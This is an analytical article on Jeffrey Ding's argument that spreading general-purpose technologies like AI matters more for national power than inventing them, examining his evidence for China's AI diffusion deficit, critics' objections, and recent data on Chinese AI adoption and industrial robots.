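# Jeffrey Ding on China's diffusion deficit and the US–China AI competition

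## Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how new technologies shift the balance of power between large states. He argues that a country gains lasting economic power from a technology such as artificial intelligence (AI) more by spreading it through its own economy than by inventing it first. He also argues that most assessments overrate China's strength in AI, because China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it.

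Ding first set out the theory at length in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). The book that grew from it, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had studied past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and found that they did not fit the usual account. Since 2017 he has run ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. He told The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, that most of his ideas about the country's weakness came from Chinese-language analysts.

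Ding breaks technological change into three phases. Invention is the first breakthrough, innovation is its first practical application, and diffusion is the spread of that application among users within a country. A country's innovation capacity is its ability to produce advances that are new to the world, and its diffusion capacity is its ability to adopt advances widely, wherever they came from. Ding says a rising power has a diffusion deficit when its innovation capacity is strong and its diffusion capacity is weak, and a diffusion surplus when the reverse is true.

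The theory applies only to general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have uses across most of the economy, and deliver their full benefits only once other industries have made their own inventions to go with them. Ding thinks AI is the most likely candidate among today's technologies, because patents in many fields cite AI patents and employers in many industries advertise for people who know AI. Both are less true of biotechnology and blockchain. He grants that being first may matter most for new drugs.

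### Two accounts of how technology makes great powers

Ding wrote against leading-sector theory, an established view in political science. George Modelski and William Thompson set it out in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), tracing the rise of successive world powers to bursts of innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes a summary of the view by Daniel Drezner, a Tufts University political scientist who later reviewed Ding's book: great powers have reached the top "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

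Ding explains the logic by imagining a country that has just invented the smartphone. For a few years, it sells smartphones to the whole world at monopoly prices. It reinvests the profits and outgrows its rivals until foreign imitators catch up.

Ding told the podcast of ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, that a general-purpose technology takes about four decades to make a substantial difference to productivity. On this view, no country can keep the technology to itself for that long, so a head start of a few years matters little. The difference between countries comes from the intensity of adoption, or how heavily their firms use the technology once it has arrived.

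Leading-sector theorists expect the gains to come mainly from one or two industries, while Ding expects them to come from small improvements in nearly all industries. A hypothetical example shows how widespread improvements can raise output more. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy doubles its productivity, total output rises by about 2%. If industries that make up 60% of the economy become 10% more productive, total output rises by about 6%.

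The two accounts therefore imply different institutions. A government that hopes to monopolise a new industry will fund frontier research, train the best specialists and stop secrets from leaking abroad. One that hopes to spread a general-purpose technology needs many competent engineers and close ties between universities and ordinary firms.

### From first appearance to national power

Ding's causal chain starts with a technology whose best uses nobody can yet see. Electricity first became important for lighting, but its largest effect on productivity came much later, in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2023), Ding explained that electricity made factories more productive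 once owners gave each machine its own electric drive and rearranged the floor. They also needed central generating stations, which required better steam turbines.

Such complementary inventions take decades, partly because people resist them. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, brought up the historian Elting Morison's account of the ironworkers of 1857, who had everything they needed to switch to steel but hesitated because the new process threatened the habits and ranks of their trade. Ding replied that a general-purpose technology requires this kind of change in every industry, not just one.

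Ding places the most emphasis on the people who adapt a general-purpose technology to different uses. He calls the education and training that widen the pool of engineers able to do this "skill infrastructure." In industrial Britain, mechanics' institutes provided it through night lectures. In the United States, it came from mechanical engineering programs at the land-grant universities, which Congress had endowed with public land. In the late twentieth century, it came from computer science degrees. In his account, James Watt, who improved the steam engine, matters less than the many British mechanics who could use iron machinery in a wide range of trades.

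Ding treats skills as one of several influences on how fast a country adopts new technology. Rich countries adopt it faster than poor ones, common technical standards and real competition between firms help, and entrenched interests get in the way. He singles out skills partly because every industry needs them and partly because researchers can compare them across countries, which is hard to do with entrenched interests. The second reason is one of convenience, and it leaves open whether skills drive adoption or merely accompany other things that do.

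With enough such engineers, the technology spreads from frontier firms to ordinary ones, such as the small business in Iowa, where Ding grew up, that he often uses as an example. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, then rises across the economy and can keep rising for decades. Because growth compounds, an economy that grows one percentage point a year faster than its rival expands by nearly 50% relative to that rival over forty years.

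The last step in the argument is from wealth to power. Ding regards economic strength as the form of power most easily converted into others, since a government can use it to build armies or gain influence abroad. In his view, a great power's economy must be both large and efficient.

### The historical cases

Ding sets the two theories against each other on three industrial revolutions.

| Period | Leading sector and its strongest country | General-purpose technology in Ding's account | Economic leader afterwards |
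|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1840 | Cotton textiles: Britain | Mechanisation with cheap iron | Britain |
| 1870–1914 | Chemicals: Germany | Interchangeable parts, made with machine tools | United States |
| 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics and semiconductor components: Japan | The computer | United States |

Both theories predict that Britain would win the First Industrial Revolution, so Ding can distinguish them there only by asking whether growth came quickly, from cotton exports, or slowly, from machinery in many trades. The later contests are better tests because the country that was strongest in the new industries did not win.

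Before 1914 the United States was well behind the scientific frontier. In chemistry, Germans won more prizes and citations. Yet by 1913 the United States led the world in chemical production. Ding (2024) uses this contrast in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* to show how counting scientific honours could mislead. American firms had scaled up basic chemical processes across many industries. Their broader advantage was in interchangeable parts. New machine tools shaped wood and metal so precisely that the owner of a broken rifle could buy a replacement part instead of a new rifle, and manufacturers then applied the method to sewing machines and bicycles.

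Production totals, however, partly reflect the size of a country's economy. Angus Maddison estimated that the American economy was about twice the size of the German one in 1913. Although the American lead in chemical output shows that second-rank science did not hold the United States back, it does not show that American industry used chemistry more intensively. Germany's strategy did not fail either. In *Research*, the summary of his work on his website, Ding says that America and Germany both overtook Britain in this period.

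The Soviet Union is Ding's example of a diffusion deficit. It did very well on the usual measures, such as research spending and doctorates in science and engineering, and it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It also pioneered continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs, so mills don't have to cast ingots and reheat them for rolling. Japan started five years later, but by 1980 it made 59% of its steel this way, compared with 10.7% in the Soviet Union. A 1969 CIA report that Ding cites had already found that the Soviet economy lacked the fast, almost biological processes by which new methods spread elsewhere.

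The steel figures show a clear gap between inventing a technology and using it. But continuous casting belongs to a single industry, so the figures are weak evidence about general-purpose technologies. The Soviet case as a whole also fits poorly with Ding's emphasis on skills. The Soviet Union had many scientists and engineers, and by Ding's own account, central planning held it back.

In a poll from the late 1980s, Americans appeared more afraid of Japan than of the Soviet Union. Japanese firms had taken commanding shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components. Japan's total factor productivity had risen to about 90% of the American level, but it stopped catching up in the 1990s. Ding argues that this happened because Japanese firms, though they exported large amounts of electronics, were slow to adopt computers themselves. Japan had a few excellent university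 centres but trained too few software engineers and let in little foreign talent, while American universities expanded computer science quickly and drew students from all over the world. Ding concedes that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to the stall.

Statistical work on larger samples gives the theory some independent support. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) tracks the spread of technologies across countries over two centuries. New technologies reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but the gap in how heavily rich and poor countries used them widened, and that gap accounts for the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century. This is good evidence that adoption matters for growth, but the study compares rich countries with poor ones, and a contest between two powers near the technological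 frontier may depend on other factors.

*Engineering Growth* (2022), by William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo, is closer to Ding's point about skills. They found that each standard deviation increase in a US county's engineers per head in 1880 is associated with about 16% higher income today, after controlling for literacy and other kinds of advanced education. Local patenting in the same period also predicts higher income, though less strongly, so the findings don't rule out a role for invention. In his own book, Ding tests a wider set of countries and finds a link between training in software engineering and the spread of computers.

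### Objections from the *Asia Policy* roundtable

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the October 2025 issue of *Asia Policy*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues praise the book but criticize several weak points.

Drezner doubts that anyone can use the theory in advance. If economists can recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed the economy, advice to spread such technologies is useless. And if green energy turns out to matter more than AI, a country might need quite different institutions to spread it. Ding answers that researchers have begun to identify candidates early. The economist Sergio Petralia, for instance, counts how many classes of patent use the vocabulary of a given technology. This measure can show that a technology has wide uses, but patents filed so far cannot show whether those uses will raise productivity.

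Drezner is also troubled by the long lag, because politicians have little reason to act on the causes of a power transition if those causes lie decades before the event. Ding points to American spending on technical training as proof that governments sometimes do act that early, and adds that scholarship can at least tell leaders which mistakes to avoid. Beyond that, he says, putting the findings into practice is the policymakers' job, not his. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives a government little help in choosing what to do first.

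Drezner's last complaint is that the book leaves out politics. Spreading a technology creates winners and losers, and Ding does not explain why some states manage the conflict better. Ding largely accepts this and offers two ideas for further work. He suggests that diffusion lacks a lobby because its benefits are spread thinly across everyone, whereas support for a single industry benefits a small group. He also suggests that decentralised systems of education and research may respond faster when the demand for skills changes.

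Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, argue that Ding's reasoning risks being circular. They say he does not specify beforehand which arrangements make for good skill infrastructure, and so risks calling a country's institutions effective because diffusion happened there. Ding replies that the form of these institutions has varied with each technology, but their function, broadening engineering knowledge, has stayed the same. This does not fully answer the criticism, since an institution's function can be seen only in its results. His numbers offer a better defence, because a researcher can count a country's engineers or computer science departments before anyone knows how far the technology will spread.

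Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might break the pattern, because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own diffusion. Ding does not address this important question in his response. If AI systems can adapt AI to each industry, a shortage of ordinary engineers will hold a country back less than it did in the age of electricity.

David Kang, of the University of Southern California, proposes a simpler explanation for why Japan's economy never equalled America's, which is that Japan had too few people. With 130 million people against 350 million, Kang writes, Japan would have needed three times American income per head. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, which fits the 1990 census count of some 249 million Americans. Ding then argues that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its income per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and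 its total output at 71%.

Those last two figures cannot rest on the same prices. A country with half of America's population and 85% of its income per head would have an economy a little over 40% as large. The 71% fits the market exchange rates of the mid-1990s, when the yen was unusually strong. Kang is right that, at comparable prices, Japan had little hope of matching the United States in size. But population cannot explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up, and Ding set out to explain productivity. Kang's argument is stronger for China, which has four times America's population and needs only a quarter of America's income per head to match its total output. Ding answers that efficiency matters as well as size.

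Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all excelled at the kinds of innovation that observers most admired, yet none of them took economic leadership. These cases weaken the claim that innovation in leading sectors determines which country leads. Ding's own explanation is harder to establish, because the United States differed from its rivals in the size of its market and its openness to immigrants as well as in its engineering schools, and with so few contenders no comparison can hold the other differences constant. The technologies are also hard to classify. Ding's thesis lists iron and steam as both candidate leading sectors and candidate general-purpose technologies of the First Industrial Revolution. The history makes it plausible that diffusion matters more than invention in the long run, but the statistical studies are better evidence for the further claim that training engineers brings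 about diffusion.

### The limits Ding sets

In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) limited the argument to states' ability to exploit new technology and keep growing faster than their rivals. It bears less on other ways technology serves a state. Ding (2023) told the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that measures of innovation may rightly come first where prestige is at stake. The argument also bears less on supply chains, because a country can use a technology in every industry and still depend on a rival for a component it cannot make.

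Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, objected that a country with the world's most productive insurers and refuse collectors could still lose a war if it could not build drones and missiles. Ding agreed that states should not give up on leading sectors, but he doubted that the decisive military uses of AI would come from a single weapon. He had studied how electricity changed warfare with Allan Dafoe, a fellow scholar of AI and international politics. People in the late nineteenth century expected electric rays that would sweep whole battlefields. Instead, armies slowly gained better communications, transport and coastal defences.

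## How Ding measured China's diffusion deficit

Ding paid little attention to diffusion in his first long study of Chinese AI, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He examined a July 2017 plan by China's cabinet, the State Council, to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. He asked how the plan fitted with earlier Chinese science policy, how strong Chinese AI already was, and what its growth might mean for safety, military power, the economy and social control. One belief he wanted to test was that China was winning an AI arms race.

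Ding built the AI Potential Index, a rough estimate of each country's share of the world's AI capability. He compared China and the United States on four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector. He measured each driver with one or more figures, expressed as shares of the world total. He averaged the shares within each driver, then took an equally weighted average of the four results.

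| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; investment in AI companies; funding for AI startups | 25.9% | 41.1% |
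| Index score | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China scored about half as much as the United States. It led only in data, which Ding measured by the number of mobile phone users because he could find no estimate of the American share of the world's data. Qi Lu, then a senior executive at the Chinese search company Baidu, had argued that data mattered most and would put China ahead. Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to draw level. Based on his figures, it would have to matter a little over five times as much, which makes his case slightly stronger.

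Some of the inputs were uncertain. One estimate put Chinese firms' share of the world's AI investment at 6.6%, and another put it at 33%. But using the second estimate for both countries raises China's score only from 17 to 19, compared with 33 for the United States.

The larger problem is that none of the figures shows how many factories, hospitals or shops used AI. Phone ownership comes closest, but Ding counted phone users as a source of training data for AI systems, not as evidence that people were using AI. In his later terms, he had compared innovation capacity and the resources behind it.

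### From research spending to use in the economy

Ding later made the neglect of diffusion his main complaint about other people's assessments. In *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) noted that the US–China commission's 2022 report to Congress contained the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. In *U.S. May Be Overstating China’s Technological Prowess*, Costigan's interview with him about his article on the diffusion deficit, Ding pointed out that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had put China ahead of the United States in 37 of 44 technologies using only measures of innovation.

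The article, published online in 2023, starts from a model of how research spending leads to economic use. Money and scientists produce papers, patents and first products, and ordinary firms adopt the results much later. Analysts tend to use figures from the early stages, partly because those figures are easy to find. Ding told Costigan that governments and researchers already track research funding, patents and publications, while measures of diffusion take more work to collect.

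Ding has some evidence that diffusion predicts growth better than invention does. He cites the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, who found that measures of how widely information about new products and processes was spreading tracked later changes in productivity more closely than research spending and patents did. He also cites an estimate that 93% of the growth in total factor productivity in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. That estimate supports the view that a country need not invent what it uses, but it does not show how far foreign knowledge spread inside each country, which is what Ding wants to measure.

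Ding took his data from the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. The 2020 edition, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2020) audited, compared 131 economies on 80 indicators. Ding sorted the indicators by where they fall on the path. The quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms went into the innovation group, and the strength of links between businesses and universities went into the diffusion group. He left out those he could not clearly place in either.

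He then averaged each country's world ranks within each group. A country that came 5th, 10th and 30th on three indicators would average 15, and a lower number is better. Ding reported these averages for China and the United States:

| | Innovation | Diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| Gap between the countries | 1.9 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

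China and the United States are almost level on innovation, but China is about 20 places behind on diffusion. This gap is central to Ding's case that China has a diffusion deficit.

However, the United States, which Ding holds up as good at diffusion, also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation. That is nearly half of China's 33-place drop. Country size may explain part of both drops. An indicator based on a country's three best universities favours large countries, which have more universities to choose from. Measures of adoption usually average over a whole population, including its poorest regions, and small rich countries do well on them. The 18-place difference between the two drops is therefore a fairer measure of what is peculiar to China than the full 33 places.

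Rich countries generally adopt technology faster, as Ding accepts. Roughly fifty of the 131 economies in the 2020 index were high-income, and China was not among them, so its average rank of 47 is about what one would expect for its income. China's innovation rank is more unusual, since WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025) lists it as the only middle-income economy in the top 30. The gap Ding found may therefore reflect research that is advanced for China's income more than any special difficulty in spreading technology.

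Ranks from a single year don't show whether a country is stuck or catching up. Ding could reply that power depends on how productive a country is, whatever the reason. That is a fair description of China's present strength, but he also wants to predict whether China will keep growing faster than the United States. A country where adoption is still low may have more room to grow. His own testimony mentions the "advantages of backwardness", the economist Alexander Gerschenkron's idea that latecomers can sometimes adopt technology faster than the pioneers.

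Ding also applied his method to the 2014 and 2017 editions of the Global Innovation Index and checked it against the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index. Using several editions guards against one unusual year. Comparing them is less useful for tracking progress because, as WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2022* (2022) notes, economies may drop in or out of the index, which can change a country's rank even when the country has not changed. The competitiveness index is not a fully independent check, because WIPO took its measure of links between businesses and universities from the Forum's survey of executives.

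### What an average of ranks can hide

Ranks don't show how far apart countries are. In the figures Ding gathered for his 2018 study, China ranked second to the United States in its number of AI companies, but it had 23% of the world's total against America's 42%. In the middle of a ranking, many countries have similar scores, so a trivial difference can separate two countries by ten places. China may therefore be further behind on innovation than a gap of 1.9 places suggests, and closer on diffusion than a gap of 20.3 places suggests.

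Ding's averages add to the uncertainty by weighting every indicator equally, although some surely matter more for productivity than others. If a group contained ten indicators, ranking 120th instead of 20th on one would worsen a country's average by ten places, about half the gap between China and the United States on diffusion.

Sorting the indicators also involves judgement. Links between businesses and universities help known methods reach ordinary firms, but they also produce new inventions, and WIPO lists them under "innovation linkages". Ding avoids some of these disputes by dropping ambiguous indicators. But he describes innovation and diffusion as entangled, and the indicators he dropped are probably the ones in which they are most entangled, so his two averages may make the two capacities look more separate than they are.

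A difference of 18 places, after allowing for the American drop, is large enough that a few debatable choices would not erase the deficit, though the precise figures deserve much less confidence than its direction.

China has since risen in the index, from 14th overall in 2020 into the top ten in 2025. It kept tenth place in 2026, with the United States third, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World’s Most Innovative Economies* (2026).

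Under Ding's distinction, most of the strengths that WIPO singled out in 2025 count as innovation rather than diffusion. China filed the most patents and had 24 of the world's top 100 innovation clusters, more than any other country. It also came first in knowledge and technology outputs. Ding is interested in how knowledge spreads within a country, but the part of that category labelled "knowledge diffusion" covers things like high-tech exports and income from licensing patents, which show knowledge leaving a country.

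China's higher overall rank therefore does not show whether its diffusion deficit has narrowed. A new calculation would also require sorting the indicators again. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) covers 139 economies and 78 indicators, so a new average would not measure quite the same thing as the old average of 47.2.

### Evidence from computers and cloud services

Ding supports the rankings with more direct evidence on digital technology. The International Telecommunication Union, another United Nations agency, combines measures of access to and use of computers and communications into an index. China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. The figure comes from a 2017 report, but Ding still wrote in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that China "ranks eighty-third in the world".

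Besides being old, the 2017 index shows little about what firms do with computers, and Ding's theory is about firms. It relied on population measures such as phone and broadband subscriptions, the share of households with a computer, and years of schooling. Ding also grants that China has done well with high-speed rail and with consumer services such as mobile payments, but he regards these as exceptions to a general pattern of slow adoption.

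Cloud computing is a better test because it concerns businesses and a technology on which much AI depends. It lets firms rent computing power over the internet, so they can run AI software without buying their own servers. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, reported that more than 85% of American firms used cloud services in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. He adds that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, smart sensors and important kinds of industrial software, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. One of these came from the research institute of Alibaba, an e-commerce company that also sells cloud services and so has some reason to emphasize slow adoption by Chinese firms.

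### Counting the people who can apply AI

Because his theory emphasizes ordinary engineers, Ding also looked for a measure of how widely a country trains them. China produces a great many computer science graduates, but he thinks raw counts are misleading when the quality of teaching varies. He therefore counted only universities where at least one researcher had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese universities met this baseline.

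A ratio of more than five to one is striking, and the low bar is sensible for measuring breadth. But the baseline measures research, which is closer to innovation than to diffusion. A college can teach students to use AI in a warehouse or a clinic without employing anyone who publishes at top conferences. The count also gives small and very large universities equal weight, so it doesn't measure how many engineers each country trains.

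A 2019 study by Prashant Loyalka and colleagues, which Ding cites, measured skills more directly by testing final-year computer science students in China, India, Russia and the United States. The American students did much better on average, and students at elite Chinese universities scored about as well as typical Americans. This supports Ding's claim that counting graduates overstates China's skills. It does not show that China has fewer competent engineers in total, since a larger number of graduates can make up for a lower average.

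Ding connects the weakness to the government's priorities. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its national income on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research. He suggests, following other scholars, that education takes longer than research to produce visible technological progress. China had begun to respond by 2018, when the education ministry approved an undergraduate major in AI, which universities quickly adopted. In a 2021 survey of people working or studying in computer vision, 7% had taken the new major. In 2023 Ding judged it too early to say how much such efforts would achieve.

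His last measure concerns the exchange of knowledge between universities and companies. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers with authors from both as China did. Ding told Costigan that much Chinese research takes place in government institutes and that the state hinders cooperation between universities and firms. Chinese AI companies were trying to improve this cooperation by setting up laboratories in universities. Xinhua, China's official news agency, had named the lack of such exchanges as one of five weaknesses in the country's supply of AI talent.

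Joint papers capture only part of the knowledge transfer Ding has in mind. Large technology companies with research laboratories write many of them, while a small manufacturer that hires a graduate to automate its inspections gains the same kind of knowledge without publishing anything. The figures suggest that American universities and leading AI companies worked together more than their Chinese counterparts did, but they provide little evidence about the ordinary firms on which the theory depends.

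### Earlier technologies as a guide to AI

Almost none of this evidence is about the use of AI. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding infers a gap in AI use from China's limited adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles, and a shortage of skilled people.

The inference is reasonable for AI that depends on those technologies. A factory with no sensors cannot easily use AI to predict when its machines will fail, and a firm that keeps its records on paper has little data to feed into a model. The inference is weaker for chatbots and coding assistants, which an employee can open in a web browser. Countries also sometimes skip a stage of technology. Many Chinese consumers went from cash to mobile payments without ever using credit cards, so a forecast of mobile payment use based on card ownership would have been badly wrong. Ding's measurements all predate the release of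 ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are better evidence of how prepared Chinese firms were for chatbots and coding assistants than of how quickly they adopted them.

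## Whether China's use of AI shows the same deficit

In his 2024 essay, Ding argues that China has an "implementation gap" between producing new AI systems and using them throughout its economy. In the first half of 2023, Chinese laboratories released more than 100 large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. But Leiphone, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that many industrial companies "do not really use large models". General models did poorly on specialised industrial tasks. Adapting them took expensive labour and computing power, and buyers had no reliable way to compare the many models on offer.

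A large manufacturer can hire engineers to solve these problems, but a small one usually cannot. Ding cites a 2020 report that found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun projects that use data to make predictions, for example to manage their supplies. He also notes that use is shallow in other countries. In April 2024 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that 7% of its American respondents and 1% of its Japanese respondents used ChatGPT daily. The essay's evidence that China has an implementation gap is therefore stronger than its evidence that the gap is wider than America's.

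Ding expects a wider gap in China partly because it lacks skilled people. By his figures, China has fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. China's labour ministry put the shortage at five million people, and many universities lack the computers and data that students need for practice. Ties between universities and companies, which Ding measured by counting joint papers, are also weak, and this slows the spread of knowledge to ordinary firms.

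Regulation is another cause. Censorship and rules about where firms may store data have made it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services. In April 2023 the government also proposed making developers verify the truth of their training data, which often comes from huge collections of web pages, though it later relaxed some of the rules. According to Ding's essay, large state-owned firms have also hesitated to hand their data to outside cloud providers because they worry about data security.

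Some of these obstacles have shrunk. A Chinese firm can now download a capable Chinese model and run it on its own servers, without sending its data to an outside provider. It still needs someone who can adapt the model, so the shortage of skills is the most persistent of the causes Ding identifies.

### The gap between the best models

Ding has also argued that China trails the United States in AI innovation. In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a June 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote that Chinese language models were years rather than months behind American ones. In a 2024 podcast interview for EIG, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding said the illusion was the belief that China was about to overtake the United States, when it was still "very much a fast follower".

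The gap is now much smaller. In April testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) put China's best models "several months or more" behind. They were still some months behind in December 2026.

The 2023 estimate is therefore out of date, but the implementation gap may remain. If China's models improve and its firms use them no more than before, its diffusion deficit grows. Better models, especially free ones, do remove one reason for not using AI. However, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China to stop offering its most powerful models for free download.

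### The case that China is spreading AI quickly

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission barely mentioned diffusion in its 2022 report to Congress. In March 2026, it published *Two Loops*, which describes a Chinese strategy of winning through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration".

The main policy is "AI Plus", which the State Council (2025) released in August 2025 to bring AI into industry, public services, government and other areas. According to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), the government wants "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" to be in wide use by 2027. Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. SESEC, a European standards office in China, reports targets of over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

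In December 2025 eight ministries followed with a plan for manufacturing. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they promise to apply three to five general-purpose models deeply in manufacturing and to develop specialised models for every industrial sector. They also plan 1,000 industrial agents and 500 applications for other firms to copy.

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, two Harvard scholars of China's political economy, make the most developed case that such policies can work. Their April 2026 working paper calls China's strategy "diffusion-forward". As the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises the paper, the central government sets a priority and local governments turn it into local targets. More than 2,000 state investment funds put money into strategic industries, including robotics. Large manufacturers then become early customers, and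 the suppliers improve their products on real production lines.

Their main example is UBTECH, a maker of humanoid robots. The city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring it into the local car industry's supply chain. UBTECH's plant there reportedly produced its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

Chen agrees with Ding that the spread of AI matters more in the end than having the best model, but they disagree about what makes it spread. Ding looks for a wide pool of engineers and open exchange between universities and firms, while Chen and Rithmire point to state money, local mandates and dense networks of suppliers. If Chen and Rithmire are right, Ding's counts of universities and joint papers leave out the main way AI spreads in China.

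The UBTECH example shows how quickly this system can produce robots, but it is weaker evidence of how useful they are. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says that humanoid robots still lack the dexterity of human hands and need models that understand physical space. The working paper also acknowledges that AI deployment remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. One would expect this concentration in a country with a diffusion deficit.

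### Industrial robots

Data on ordinary factory robots go back further. In 2024 Ding, relying on reports from several years earlier, listed them among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body whose members include robot makers, has more recent figures.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,000 |
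| Robots in use in 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024 | 166 | 307 |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). But the United States was still well ahead in robots per worker, which better measures how intensively a country uses them. Earlier figures from the International Federation of Robotics had made China look more automated. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, counted all of the country's manufacturing workers and estimated 167 robots per 10,000 workers. The federation then used updated Chinese labour data to revise its figure to 166.

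Judging by figures for 2024, China has between nine and ten times as many manufacturing workers as the United States. Relative to those workforces, the two countries installed robots at about the same rate in 2025, roughly 30 for every 10,000 workers. China's lead in new robots therefore comes almost entirely from its larger manufacturing workforce.

China is catching up all the same, probably because more of the robots Americans buy replace old ones. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* reports that robots per worker rose 17% in China in 2024 and 4% in North America. If China kept up that pace and the United States matched the North American average, China would reach the American level around 2029. China ranks 22nd in the world, above the world average of 132. "Slow" is no longer a fair description of China's adoption, though its robot density is still below even the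 American level.

The robots are also unevenly spread across industries. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took 72% of China's new robots in 2025. Popa (2026), in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*, adds that installations fell 37% in food and drink and 92% in textiles. A general-purpose technology needs to reach many more industries than this.

Most factory robots repeat programmed movements, so the figures provide little direct evidence about AI. They matter because Ding predicted slow adoption of AI based on slow adoption of earlier technologies, and the robot data no longer supports that prediction as well as it once did.

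### Targets, jobs and the courts

The AI Plus targets are government goals, which may be far from what firms do. The reported results are also hard to interpret. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, cites the industry ministry's finding that more than 30% of manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million, had adopted AI by the end of 2025. China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter, cites a different estimate, in which the share of Chinese industry using AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year. A firm can count toward either figure by trying AI in one small part of its business, and the ministry's figure leaves out the smallest manufacturers.

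The government's fear of unemployment may also slow adoption. *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes the case of Liu, whom a Beijing company replaced with an automated system. In 2025 a court ruled that this was not a valid reason for dismissal. The company first had to try renegotiating the contract, retraining Liu or finding Liu another job within the company. Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a model for similar disputes.

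The ruling restricts dismissals, but a firm may still automate a job if it finds the worker other work. The ruling may hinder reorganisation more than automation. Electric motors raised productivity most after owners rearranged their factories, and an employer that cannot easily change its workforce has less to gain from reorganising work around AI. However, a single ruling does not show how often courts will protect workers.

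Chen expects less resistance from local governments. China's leading AI cities depend on migrant workers who lack local residence registration, so local officials have no formal political responsibility for them. Chen also thinks AI will displace office workers more than skilled tradespeople, which could worsen graduate unemployment.

Singer also worries about that prospect in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*. The plan might fail because local governments are short of money and duplicate one another's projects. If it succeeds, it could eliminate jobs faster than the state can manage the resulting unrest. AI Plus calls for assessing the risks to employment, so the government has at least foreseen this problem.

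### Ding's view in 2025 and 2026

Ding still does not think China is likely to win. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he distinguishes an "innovation sprint" to build AI with general, human-like abilities in the next few years from a "diffusion marathon" to spread AI through the economy over a much longer period. He thinks the United States should prepare for the marathon.

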